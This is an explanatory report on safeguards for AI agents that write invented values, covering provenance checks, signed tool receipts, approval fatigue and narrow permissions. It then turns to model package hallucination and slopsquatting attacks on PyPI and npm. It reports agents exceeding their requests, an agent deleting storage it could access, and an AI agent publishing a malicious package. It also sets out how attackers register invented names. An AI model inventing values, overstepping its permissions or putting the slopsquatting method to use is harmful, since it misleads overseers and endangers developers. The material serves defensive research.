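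A program can also check whether the things named in a call exist. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built *StateMirror*, a tool for coding agents that works out which files and code modules a command needs and looks for them before the command runs. In a test on 2,508 actions, 94.0% of its warnings were correct, and it found about 72% of the faulty calls, a figure inferred from the published scores. The check took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 17.7 seconds for a language-model judge. After a warning, agents corrected at least 95% of the faulty calls.

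Most of the calls StateMirror blocks would have failed anyway, so its main benefit is saved work. In 79 tasks affected by such errors, it cut the agents' running time by 15.8%. It misses calls that run successfully with wrong values, and it lets a call through when it can't determine whether something exists.

### Limits on the value

A rule can limit the value as well as its format, for example by setting a minimum price. The shop could also forbid price changes of more than 10% a day, which would stop the kettle falling below $36. That rule blocks a price of $32.34, even when the agent is correctly responding to a real sale at $33. If the agent invents a rival price of $37, it sets the price at $36.26, which the rule allows. A tighter limit would block more prices based on invented data, but also more genuine price cuts.

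Rules can also depend on what the agent has already done. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can require an agent to look up a flight's details before cancelling it. The kettle shop could allow a price change only if the web tool has returned a price for the rival's kettle that morning. This would block both invented prices, because the page never supplied a price.

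Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for customer service in retail, airlines and telecoms. Enforcing them reduced the number of forbidden calls that changed records from at least 33 to zero. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the rules. This fell to 68.9% when a blocked agent was told only that its call hadn't run, and to 70.9% when it was also told which rule it had broken. The smaller drop could be due to chance. Few of the rules dealt specifically with invented data, and the system can enforce a rule only if somebody has written it correctly.

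Some systems also look for a value that the rules would allow. LeanGuard's search, run only on recorded calls, found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 calls blocked because of an argument's value. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that works out permitted values from earlier calls. But automatic repair could hide an invented value. Raising the kettle's price from $26.95 to $28 would satisfy the cost rule, but the new price would still come from a made-up figure, and the owner would lose a useful warning.

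### Provenance checks

A provenance check traces where the rival's price came from, so it can catch $33 as easily as $27.50. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents one such check, ProvenanceGuard, which examines only writes. A language model first decides whether the tool suits the task. It then searches the user's request and earlier tool results for evidence supporting each value, and finally checks whether the request has more than one reasonable meaning. ProvenanceGuard exempts text that the agent has to compose, such as the body of an email, so it could miss a false claim in the kettle's advert.

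The researchers tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 language models. The test closest to the kettle problem used 62 runs of office tasks that contained a wrong write. ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7% of these runs on average, compared with 32.4% for a model that only judged whether the action fitted the request. Its miss rate ranged from 0.3% with Gemini 3 Flash to 51.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On another 148 runs, mostly with unclear requests, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% and the judging model missed 44.3%.

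ProvenanceGuard also intervened in 13.0% of 326 successful office runs, compared with 31.2% for the simple judge. Some of those interventions may have been justified because the request was unclear. ProvenanceGuard cost about one cent per case on average. With one of the faster commercial models, it took 2.9 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a daily price change but could be annoying in a conversation.

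A check that wrongly stops even a modest share of good writes can stop far more good writes than bad ones. Suppose agents make 10,000 writes and 1% contain an invented value. A check that misses 18.7% of bad writes and stops 13.0% of good ones will stop 81 bad writes and 1,287 good ones, or about 16 good ones for every bad one. This is only an illustration, because She and colleagues measured whole runs, not single writes.

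A safeguard can also look effective just because it blocks a lot. Gurram tested a lightweight monitor that withheld suspicious answers. It reduced the number of wrong answers, but no more than withholding the same share of answers at random.

### Calculated values and missing evidence

A strict provenance check can reject values that an agent has calculated correctly. *CAST* (2026) instructs a checker to accept only values that appear word for word in the allowed sources. Such a checker would reject the kettle's correct price of $37.24 because the rival's page lists $38. ProvenanceGuard, by contrast, allows values that follow from the evidence. Its paper gives the example of a $1,700 payment, which follows from two months' rent at $850.

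Checkers still have trouble with values whose source they can't see. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that judge tool arguments. When the researchers shortened old tool results, as developers often do to save space, the judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often if the supporting text had been removed. They also accepted correct default values 14 to 51 points less often than values visible in the request, even though the tool's description stated the default.

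In a further test, the researchers hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value in view. Four judges scored the correct value above a wrong one in only 40% to 49% of comparisons, no better than chance. To fix this, Ma and colleagues have a separate model read the full history, without seeing the agent's proposed value, and write down what the value should be and why. With this note, the judges ranked the correct value higher in more than 98% of comparisons.

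Showing a judge where a value appears does not reliably stop it from accepting a wrong one. When the researchers added passages containing 59 wrong values, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of those values. The kettle agent's own note, "rival: $27.50", could mislead a judge in the same way.

Another approach is to label every value with its sources. In the system described in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), a value made from several others keeps all their source labels and the lowest of their trust levels. The calculated price of $37.24 would therefore keep its link to the rival's page. The system is meant to stop prompt injection, so its results don't show how well it would catch invented values. The checkout would also have to keep the labels when it stores the values.

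### Signed records of tool calls

Provenance checks need a reliable record of what the tools returned. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes that the program running the agent create a signed receipt for each tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and selected facts, such as a price. The model never receives the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt. It labels each statement in its answer with the supporting receipt, and a program checks the statement against that receipt.

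Basu tested the method on 1,800 made-up scenarios, of which 1,200 contained deliberate errors. It detected 91% of the errors, raised false alarms in 4% of the clean scenarios and added 12 milliseconds per answer. Asking a model the same question twice and comparing the answers detected 45%. The 91% figure may be slightly too high, because the six types of error were equally common and their published detection rates average about 87%. Real errors may also be harder to spot than the ones Basu inserted.

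The method uses receipts to check an agent's reports, but not the values it writes to a live system. In the kettle shop, the receipt for the rival's page would contain no price, so the method should flag the agent's report that the rival charges $33. By then, the checkout would already have the new price. A developer could run the same comparison before the `set_price` call, but Basu didn't test this.

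### When the source is wrong

If the rival's page lists the kettle at $33 by mistake, the agent's price of $32.34 still passes both the receipt and provenance checks. In Basu's test, 1.3% of the claims marked "Fully Verified" were wrong, mainly because the tool's output was wrong.

A correct source can also become outdated before the agent writes. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, describe an agent that reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and then tries to publish it. The snapshot may have changed in the meantime. A program could block publication after any change, but this would also stop the agent after a harmless update to an audit record. The program can avoid this problem by checking whether the snapshot is still valid at the moment of publication.

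The kettle shop could similarly reread the rival's price just before changing its own, and ignore changes elsewhere on the page. A second reading wouldn't catch a mistake that is still on the page. Comparing the price with another website might catch it, but that would add another tool that can fail.

### Human approval

A person can catch errors that the rules don't cover, but only if the approval request shows the right information. "Set the kettle to $32.34?" looks like an ordinary discount. A request that adds "old price $40, rival's price $33, no source found" gives the owner a reason to refuse. Most approval requests in current products show only the raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

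People also stop reading approval requests when they see too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make the effect of the command clear. These are reported problems, so they don't show how often approval prevents harm.

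In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among people who review code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the code in their early reviews and 36.8% in their later ones, and they put less effort into their comments. Better agents could explain some of the rise, but the rise remained after the researchers controlled for calendar time. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

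*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Frequent approval therefore doesn't always mean that a user has stopped paying attention. These users may prefer to watch the work as a whole instead of approving every step, which works better for a long coding task than for a price change that takes effect immediately.

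The best way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask less often. Anthropic reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox, with actions there approved automatically, cut approval requests by 84%. But a sandbox can't contain a price change on a live checkout, so the kettle shop could ask for approval only when a price has no source or has changed a lot. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* says that screening by risk is the only approach claimed to offer both high security and few requests, but found no product that used it.

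Approval should also apply only to the exact call the person saw. In LeanGuard, a confirmation covers one action with specific arguments, and the agent can use it only once. An owner's approval of $37.24 would therefore not let the agent set $32.34.

### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit the damage an invented value can do, even when no check detects it. At PocketOS, for example, a token that couldn't delete storage would have prevented the loss, whatever the agent assumed. The kettle agent needs permission to change prices, but not to issue refunds or reprice the whole shop.

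Removing too many permissions can make an agent almost useless. Sankar and colleagues gave agents read-only access in a test of prompt injection. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where tasks rarely required changing data, task success stayed at about 75%. Read-only access would therefore suit an agent that researches prices for the owner, but not one that has to set them.

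An agent can also make a bad write with a permission it needs. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to while staying within the allowed workspace. The kettle agent's invented price is a similar problem, because the owner allowed the agent to set the kettle's price.

### Undoing a write

Undoing a change helps only after somebody notices the error, and it can't reverse sales already made at the wrong price. The means of recovery must also be somewhere the agent can't access. At PocketOS, the agent could access the backups.

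The shop could hold each new price for an hour before customers see it, and use that time to check the rival's page again. This would make a bad price much easier to cancel, but the shop would respond more slowly to real price cuts. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests should show whether the user can recover from an action, which would help people decide which requests need the most attention.

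A retry can duplicate a write, as it did in Dip and colleagues' tests. Zheng and colleagues note that this can happen when a tool completes the write but the confirmation never arrives. LeanGuard records each permitted call before it runs and doesn't automatically repeat a call if its result is unknown. Someone then has to check whether the call went through, which takes time but is usually easier than recovering a duplicate payment.

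## How often do models name software packages that do not exist?

In a test of five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, between one in 28 and one in 20 of the packages the models named when writing code did not exist (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). The rate is usually higher for small models, and it rises when a request pushes a model to name a package. Some published rates are too high because researchers counted correct code as a hallucination.

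### How researchers count invented packages

Researchers usually give a model thousands of coding questions, collect the package names in its answers and check whether each name exists in a registry such as PyPI or npm.

The names appear in install commands, such as `pip install Pillow`, and in import statements, such as `import PIL`. An import statement is part of the program and loads a module, which is a unit of code inside a package.

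Both of these lines are correct and refer to the same image software, because the Pillow package contains a module named PIL. A counting program that treats every import as a package name would search for a package named PIL. If the registry has no package with the module's name, the program counts correct code as a hallucination. The command `pip install PIL` would be a real mistake, because the package is called Pillow.

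Studies report their results as one of two rates:

- **Mention-level rate:** hallucinated package references divided by all package references
- **Generation-level rate:** answers with at least one hallucinated reference divided by all answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Forty name no package, and the other 60 name 120 packages between them. Six of those packages don't exist, and they appear in four of the answers. The mention-level rate is 6/120, or 5%, and the generation-level rate is 4/100, or 4%. If the model had refused more questions, its generation-level rate would probably have been lower, even if it invented the same share of the packages it named.

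### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large test in *We Have a Package for You!* They collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models, three of them commercial models from OpenAI and 13 of them open models that anyone can download. Half of the coding tasks given to the models came from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other for help. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

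The researchers ignored import statements because of the problem with module names. They took package names from install commands, which appeared in only about 7% of the output. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages would help with the original task. They then compared all the names with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024.

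The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of these references were hallucinated. The share of hallucinated references averaged 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. It ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in Python to 35.71% for CodeLlama 7B in JavaScript. The models invented 205,474 distinct names. Churilov notes that *Importing Phantoms* (2025), by Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, reports comparable rates for a partly overlapping set of models.

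Spracklen and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound, because somebody may already have registered some of the invented names, which would make them look real. But their method could also have raised the rates. When they asked which packages would help with a task, their instructions required the answer to begin with a package name, so a model had no acceptable way to say that the task needed none. This resembles the required product field in Menxhiqi and Marinova's tests.

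Models can make up package names much more often when the prompt asks for a package. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate for Python was 8.36% when it answered ordinary questions and 37.09% when the prompt asked it to name a package. Results for the same model also vary between studies. In an earlier test, the security researcher Bar Lanyado found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% and 4.05% in Python.

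### Which names come back

To test whether invented package names were random errors, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had led a model to invent a name and asked each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 58% appeared again more than once, including 43% that appeared all ten times, while 39% never appeared again. The repetition matters because an attacker gains little from registering a name that no model will use again.

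Some of this repetition may come from the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. In the main test, the models answered the questions about packages at a temperature of 0.01, which makes repeated answers almost identical. If the repeated questions used the same setting, people who use the models at a higher temperature would probably see the same name repeated less often.

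The 16 models mostly invented different names. Although several models came from the same families, 81% of the names were invented by one model and no other. The names weren't usually misspellings of real ones. Among 76,489 distinct names invented for Python, only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package name, and 48.6% differed by at least six.

Spracklen and colleagues also checked whether the models could have learned any of the names from real software. Only 133 of the names, or 0.17%, belonged to packages that PyPI had since removed, which was fewer than the researchers expected. Confusion between languages was more common, as 8.7% of the names belonged to real JavaScript packages. Models also invented more packages when asked about topics or packages that had become popular in the past year.

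In a further test, three of the four models identified their own invented names more than 75% of the time when asked whether each package was valid. A model may therefore have some information that a name is wrong and still use it, much like the small models in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

### Five models in 2026

Churilov put the same two sets of questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. He took package names from install commands and import statements, and checked them against the live registries in November. A name counted as hallucinated only if its package didn't exist when the model used it. This matters because somebody registered about 1% of the invented names over the next six months.

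Before the check, Churilov removed names that the registries would reject and modules that come with the programming language. He also removed correct Python imports, using a list that matches about 1,157 module names to their packages. However, he kept a module's name in the count if the model had also told the user to install a package by that name.

Claude Haiku 4.5 made one of the remaining errors when asked for code to monitor a program. It imported `@opentelemetry/auto`, a package that does not exist on npm. The name looks plausible because npm has 170 other packages whose names begin with `@opentelemetry/`. An outsider can't register the missing name because that prefix, known as a scope, already has an owner.

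| Model | Python references | JavaScript references | All references | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The first three columns of percentages are mention-level rates, and the last is the generation-level rate. GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst on the mention-level rate and best on the generation-level rate, mainly because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.51% of the questions. Among the remaining questions, about 3.1% of its answers contained an invented package, which puts it in the middle of the group.

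The large gap between commercial and open models has disappeared in this comparison, but DeepSeek V3.2 is the only open model in it. The 2024 average of 21.7% came mostly from much smaller models. Churilov limits his conclusion to leading models and says smaller or older ones may still have rates like those of 2024.

### Have models improved since 2024?

Churilov concludes that the leading models of 2026 are at about the level of the best commercial models of 2024, but the comparison differs by language. In Python, the newer models' rates of 4.38% to 5.95% are no better than those of OpenAI's three models in the 2024 study, which were 3.59%, 4.05% and 5.76%. In JavaScript, all five newer models had rates below 3%, compared with 4.00%, 5.29% and 8.65% for the older models.

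Models invented package names more often in JavaScript than in Python in 2024, but every model tested in 2026 did so more often in Python. Churilov's untested explanation is that Python package names follow more varied conventions, which gives a model more ways to combine familiar words into a wrong name. Python's count of invented names may also include some correct imports, because his list of module names leaves out rare ones. He argues that miscounted imports don't explain the reversal, since it remained after he removed the imports on his list.

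The comparison is also less exact because the two studies collected names differently. Churilov read package names from the models' answers without asking the models to list any. The Stack Overflow results suggest that this made a difference. Stack Overflow questions produced higher rates of made-up names than tasks based on package descriptions in 29 of Spracklen and colleagues' 30 tests, but lower rates for all five models in Churilov's study. Some Stack Overflow questions need no package, so a model that has to name one anyway may be more likely to make it up.

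If the older method raised the rates, the newer models have improved less than the JavaScript figures suggest, and may have become worse in Python. Settling this would require testing both generations of models with the same method.

Churilov's rates have other limitations. The questions had been public since January 2025, so some of the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low. GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning to save money. DeepSeek's service may have switched to a newer model during the test or shortly afterwards. Churilov collected only one answer to each question from each model, so his study doesn't show how often a model gives the same name when asked again. None of the five models could search the web or a registry, and none is among the most capable models of December 2026.

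### The names that all five models invent

In Churilov's study, all five models invented 104 of the same package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study, but his figures imply that they account for about 42% of all hallucinated references. A name counts as shared if every model used it at least once in about 40,000 answers, even in response to different questions. With more answers, the number of shared names would probably be higher.

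These shared names look much more like real ones than the names in the 2024 study did. Fifty-four of them differ by one character from a registered package. This may be partly because the registries have grown. PyPI had about 573,000 packages at the time of the earlier study and 857,000 in July 2026, so any invented name is now more likely to closely resemble a registered one.

Churilov proposes two reasons why models from different companies invent the same names. The first is that they learn from many of the same public web pages. If tutorials often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, several models could learn the same wrong name. The second is that models extend a real naming pattern too far. Ember, a toolkit for building websites, has modules with names such as `@ember/service`, which look like npm packages. These modules come with Ember's main package, but all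 five models treated four of them as separate packages.

In the test, 148 of the 209 JavaScript references to shared names were to the four Ember names. These references were wrong, but an attacker couldn't register the names because they use Ember's own scope.

The Ember names are good evidence for the second explanation, at least in those four cases. The first is harder to test, because that would mean searching the models' training text for the wrong names. The overlap between models doesn't settle the question. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of the 1,005 names that either invented, or about 34%, and Churilov can't tell whether this comes from similar training data or similar naming habits. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overlap of less than 18%, even though they come from the same company.

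### Corrections to earlier figures

Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported 127 shared names, of which an outsider could register 53. The fourth version, from November 2026, replaces both figures. The first three versions compared names with package lists from 2025, so they missed newer packages. They also counted correct imports as hallucinations whenever a module and its package had different names.

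The figure of 127 was wrong even by the original method. Churilov rechecked the stored data, found 139 shared names, and removed 35 of them. Of those 35, 26 came only from correct imports, five belonged to packages that already existed, and one was an error in extracting the name from an answer. He couldn't determine the status of the other three.

The figure of 53 came from outside reviews of the old list. PyPI's security team said an outsider could register 41 of the Python names but didn't say which ones. Socket, a security company, identified 12 of the JavaScript names as available. Churilov has since removed 33 Python names from the list, and it isn't clear how many of the 41 were among them. He has asked PyPI for the 41 names and gives no new total.

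The corrections also lowered each model's hallucination rate by about a fifth. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 4.62% to 3.63%. Of the 296 references removed from its count, 189 were correct imports that had been counted as hallucinations, so this mistake caused most of the error in Haiku's original rate. The same mistake could easily occur in other studies that count imports.

### Smaller models and other languages

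Larger models often invent fewer packages, but the size of the improvement depends on the programming language. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four languages and found that all eight invented packages. In Python, 35.6% of the package mentions from a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters were invented, compared with 12.6% for one with 6.7 billion. In Rust, the rates were closer, at 49.1% for the smaller model and 44.8% for the larger.

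Some rates in other languages include mistakes that aren't complete inventions. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* reports a rate of 74.4% for Llama 3.1 8B in PHP. The PHP rates were high mainly because models often gave only part of the name that the PHP package format requires. A developer might recognise the intended package from part of its name, but the name is still wrong.

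### Prompts that invite invention

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 short requests for Python code to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers. Some requests were routine, some needed obscure packages, and 105 were meant to make the model invent a package, for example by asking for the newest and most capable one for a job. A program checked the packages in each answer and, if any seemed made up, let the model try once more.

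The model failed both attempts on 0% to 10% of requests in the most routine categories, and on 40% to 73% in the categories most likely to make it invent a package. Over all 300 requests, it failed both attempts on 28.7%. These figures count only requests where a retry didn't help, so they aren't directly comparable with the mention-level or generation-level rate.

They probably also overstate how often the model invented a package. Across all the runs, including some with a larger Llama model, the program flagged 179 package references as hallucinated, but about half of those packages existed on PyPI. The program flagged these because their registry entries looked suspicious, for example by listing no maintainer. Raj and Sahu describe many of them as low-quality imitations of real packages.

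In Raj and Sahu's list of flagged names, at least 52 of the 90 flags on existing packages were for names that are also modules in well-known packages, including 36 for `pil`, the module in Pillow. The program read import statements as well as install commands, so a simpler explanation for many of these flags may be that the code was correct. They had added a correction for module names, but for security reasons it worked only when PyPI had no package under the name. PyPI does have an entry for `pil`, so the correction didn't apply.

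Ten of the requests asked the model to use made-up packages by name. Llama 3.1 8B used the exact name in one case, a similar but still suspicious name in three, and real alternatives in six.

In another test, models were much easier to mislead. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes 17 models' answers to 270 impossible requests. Twelve of these involved packages that don't exist on npm, and ten of the twelve fooled at least 16 of the models. On average, the models were about seven times more likely to accept a correctly spelled fictional package than a misspelt name. In such cases the user supplies the name, so the model's error is failing to check it rather than inventing it, but the danger is the same if somebody then installs the package.

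### Do agents that can search do better?

An agent with access to a registry can look up a package before using it, and even if it doesn't, it gets an error when it tries to install one that doesn't exist. This very likely reduces the number of invented names in finished programs. Spracklen and colleagues tested a simple version of lookup by adding the names of relevant real packages to each prompt. This cut the hallucination rate from 16.14% to 12.24% for DeepSeek 6.7B and from 26.28% to 13.40% for CodeLlama 7B. The models received at most five suggestions from a fixed collection and couldn't look anything up themselves.

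Park's *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro, compares coding agents with ordinary models. A language model wrote 100 tasks that involved building web apps with very recent Python packages. Park gave all the tasks to eleven models, picked the ten tasks that produced the most hallucinations, and ran those by hand on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Claude Code could search the web, and Codex could run the code it wrote. Park connected Cursor to services for web search, current software documentation and breaking tasks into steps.

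According to the report, the agents invented about half as many packages as the models did, and Cursor invented the fewest. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Park chose the ten tasks because the models had done badly on them, but some of those results were probably bad luck, so the same models might have done better on a second attempt. The agents also differed from one another in many ways, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of Cursor's advantage came from searching.

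The tasks were also flawed, because the model that wrote them had invented some of the packages they asked for. The report details five tasks in which the agents named 11 packages that weren't on PyPI. Eight of those names came from the tasks, two were real npm packages, and an agent seems to have made up the last one itself. These examples therefore mostly show agents following a bad request without checking it.

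Some of the names Park counted may not have been errors. For example, the report lists the module name of a well-known monitoring toolkit as an invented package. The program that produced the list had read that name from an import statement.

An agent that can search the web won't necessarily check that a package name is real. Park asked one such agent, OpenAI's Deep Research, to build a small web application. The code failed to run, and ChatGPT suggested installing a missing package to fix it. PyPI had no such package, so the installation failed too.

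Churilov excluded agents with search from his study and says that looking up information could eliminate hallucinations in such systems. Testing this would require giving the same agent the same ordinary tasks with and without search, and recording both the package names it first proposed and the packages it finally installed. Otherwise, a low hallucination rate in the finished programs could hide failed attempts to install invented packages.

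## How does slopsquatting work, and have attackers used it?

In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that models tend to invent and waits for a developer or an agent to install it. Researchers have shown with harmless packages that such names attract downloads, and malware later appeared under at least one name that a model had invented. Security companies have also called two large campaigns on npm slopsquatting. But in none of the cases below has anyone shown that a real victim installed an attacker's package because a model made up its name.

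### The published threat model

Churilov takes his threat model from Spracklen and colleagues. An attacker finds which package names a model tends to invent and publishes malicious code under one of them. Later, a developer asks the same model or a related one for code. The model's answer includes the invented name, the developer's installer fetches the attacker's package, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

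The attacker uses the model as an ordinary customer would, without breaking into the AI company's systems or having special access to the victim's computer. Publishing a package is free, and Churilov writes that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. That is less true of npm since it began scanning for malware in July 2026, but an attacker can still publish a package that looks harmless and fetches its malicious code later.

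The number of installs an attacker can expect from one registered name is roughly:

Q × p × f

Here Q is the number of requests that might lead a model to the name, p is the chance that an answer contains it, and f is the chance that someone then installs it. If developers made 10,000 such requests a month, the name appeared in 0.5% of the answers, and developers installed it one time in five, the attacker would get ten installs a month. The attack depends on models repeating names, which Spracklen and colleagues found they often do. Otherwise p would be close to zero for any single name.

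### Typosquatting and dependency confusion

Slopsquatting is the newest of several ways to get someone to install the wrong package. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a package to a public registry with the same name as one a company uses only internally. If the company's installer also checks the public registry, it may fetch the attacker's package instead. Alex Birsan publicised the technique in 2021, and attackers still use it. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported 33 malicious npm packages whose names imitated the internal packages of real organisations.

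| | Typosquatting | Dependency confusion | Slopsquatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A person mistypes a name | An installer looks for a private package in a public registry | A model makes up a name |
| What the name resembles | A popular public package | It exactly matches a private package | Sometimes a real package, sometimes nothing |
| What the attacker has to know | Which packages are popular | A company's internal names | Which names models tend to invent |

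Unlike dependency confusion, where the installer looks for the right name in the wrong place, slopsquatting relies on a name that is itself wrong, even if the developer copies it perfectly. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, argues that a check for similar spelling therefore has nothing to compare an invented name with. That is often true, but 54 of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented are one character away from a registered package.

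An attacker who registers one of those 54 names could catch both people who mistype a name and people who follow a model's suggestion. No one can tell from the name alone which group the attacker was targeting, so many reports of slopsquatting are hard to assess.

### When an agent runs the install command

An agent can invent a package name and install the package within a few turns of its loop, before anyone has looked at the package's page. This raises f in the formula above. If agents installed the name 90% of the time instead of 20%, the same 10,000 requests would give the attacker 45 installs a month.

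AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026) makes the same argument without numbers. AWS expects slopsquatting to look "less like a curiosity and more like a scalable delivery channel" as companies let agents install packages with little human review.

Agents can also be more careful than people. According to the security company TrendAI, Claude Code searches the web to check that a package exists before suggesting it. This works well if nobody has registered the name, because the search finds nothing and the agent can choose another package. Once an attacker has registered it, the search finds a package, and the agent must also judge whether that package is trustworthy.

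Some evidence suggests that agents will install a package that no trusted source has published. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes researchers who registered a few unclaimed names found in companies' documentation for AI tools. Within an hour, they received the first signal from a machine running their code. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, the names could be outdated as well as hallucinated. The experiment therefore shows how readily agents follow written instructions, but it doesn't measure how often they install packages whose names they made up.

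### The first test package

In June 2023, Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, warned in *Can you trust ChatGPT’s package recommendations?* that attackers could use ChatGPT's invented packages to get malicious code onto developers' machines. He had asked GPT-3.5 Turbo 457 questions on more than 40 subjects, and for almost 30% of the questions it recommended at least one package that didn't exist.

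Lanyado repeated the work on a larger scale at another company, Lasso Security, and published it in March 2024 as *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. He called the technique "AI Package Hallucination". Several models repeatedly generated instructions to run `pip install huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has a command called `huggingface-cli`, but it comes with a package of a different name. Lanyado uploaded an empty package as `huggingface-cli` to see who would install it.

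ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* (2024) reports more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and adds that it's unclear whether AI-generated code led to the downloads. Lanyado also found that several large companies used or recommended the package, including Alibaba, whose installation instructions for a research project included the wrong command.

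Neither download figure is a number of victims. The package was empty, so it harmed nobody, and a registry counts repeated downloads by the same computer. Companies often have servers that reinstall all of a project's packages each time they build it. If 330 such servers each reinstalled the package once a day, they could produce about 30,000 downloads in three months.

Automated scanners also download new packages. StepSecurity describes a malicious package that an AI agent published on the real PyPI, which it treated as a simulation. Fifteen systems, including one malware scanner, installed the package within an hour. Lanyado accounted for scanner downloads by uploading a second dummy package, which let him estimate their number.

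That comparison can remove the scanners from the count, but it can't show why everyone else downloaded the package. A person who knows the `huggingface-cli` command might guess that the package has the same name, without asking a model. The wrong line in Alibaba's instructions could have come from the same guess, and anyone who followed those instructions would have added to the count. The test showed that a name models invent can attract thousands of downloads, but not how many of those downloads the models caused.

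Seth Larson, the Python Software Foundation's security developer-in-residence, coined the name "slopsquatting" for the attack in April 2025, two years after Lanyado's first article. The word combines "typosquatting" with "slop", a slang term for low-quality AI output. Andrew Nesbitt, a software developer, then popularised it on the social network Mastodon.

### The react-codeshift case

An invented package name can spread without any model inventing it again, as happened with `react-codeshift`. On 17 October 2025, someone added 47 machine-written skills to a public collection for AI agents, apparently without any human review. At least two of them included instructions to run `npx react-codeshift`, which fetches and runs the package with that name, but nobody had ever published one.

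Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, thinks a language model combined the names of `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real tools that help programmers update old code automatically. The invented commands included file paths like those the real tools use, so they would have looked normal to most programmers.

Other users then copied the skills. By January 2026, the name was in 237 repositories (online folders for code) on GitHub, and Eriksen traced them all to the original collection. About 100 were direct copies that kept the file in the same place. One user had put it in more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was large or popular.

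Eriksen found the name while looking for commands that refer to unpublished packages, and registered it as an empty package on 14 January. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. He says an unused new package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from scanners and services that copy the registry, and none after that.

He concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills. This is likely, because the skills were written for agents and the downloads continued after they would normally have stopped. But npm's figures don't identify who ran a command, so a person trying out the skill would look the same as an agent. There were also only twelve of these downloads, so a few unusually slow scanners could account for many of them.

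Eriksen calls the case slopsquatting in practice. A model almost certainly invented the name, but Eriksen registered it to protect users, and nobody was harmed. The case also differs from the published threat model, in which a model has to repeat the name for each new victim. Here, a model needed to invent the name only once, because people then spread it by copying it.

### Does anyone register invented names?

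Churilov checked the invented names in his study about six months after the models produced them. Of 2,282 names, 25 (1.1%) now belonged to registered packages, 22 on PyPI and three on npm.

One of the 25 had contained malware, which npm had removed. One was an empty package whose publisher described it as a reservation, and another contained no code. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Between one and 23 of the registrations could therefore have been malicious, which is 0.04% to 1.0% of all the invented names.

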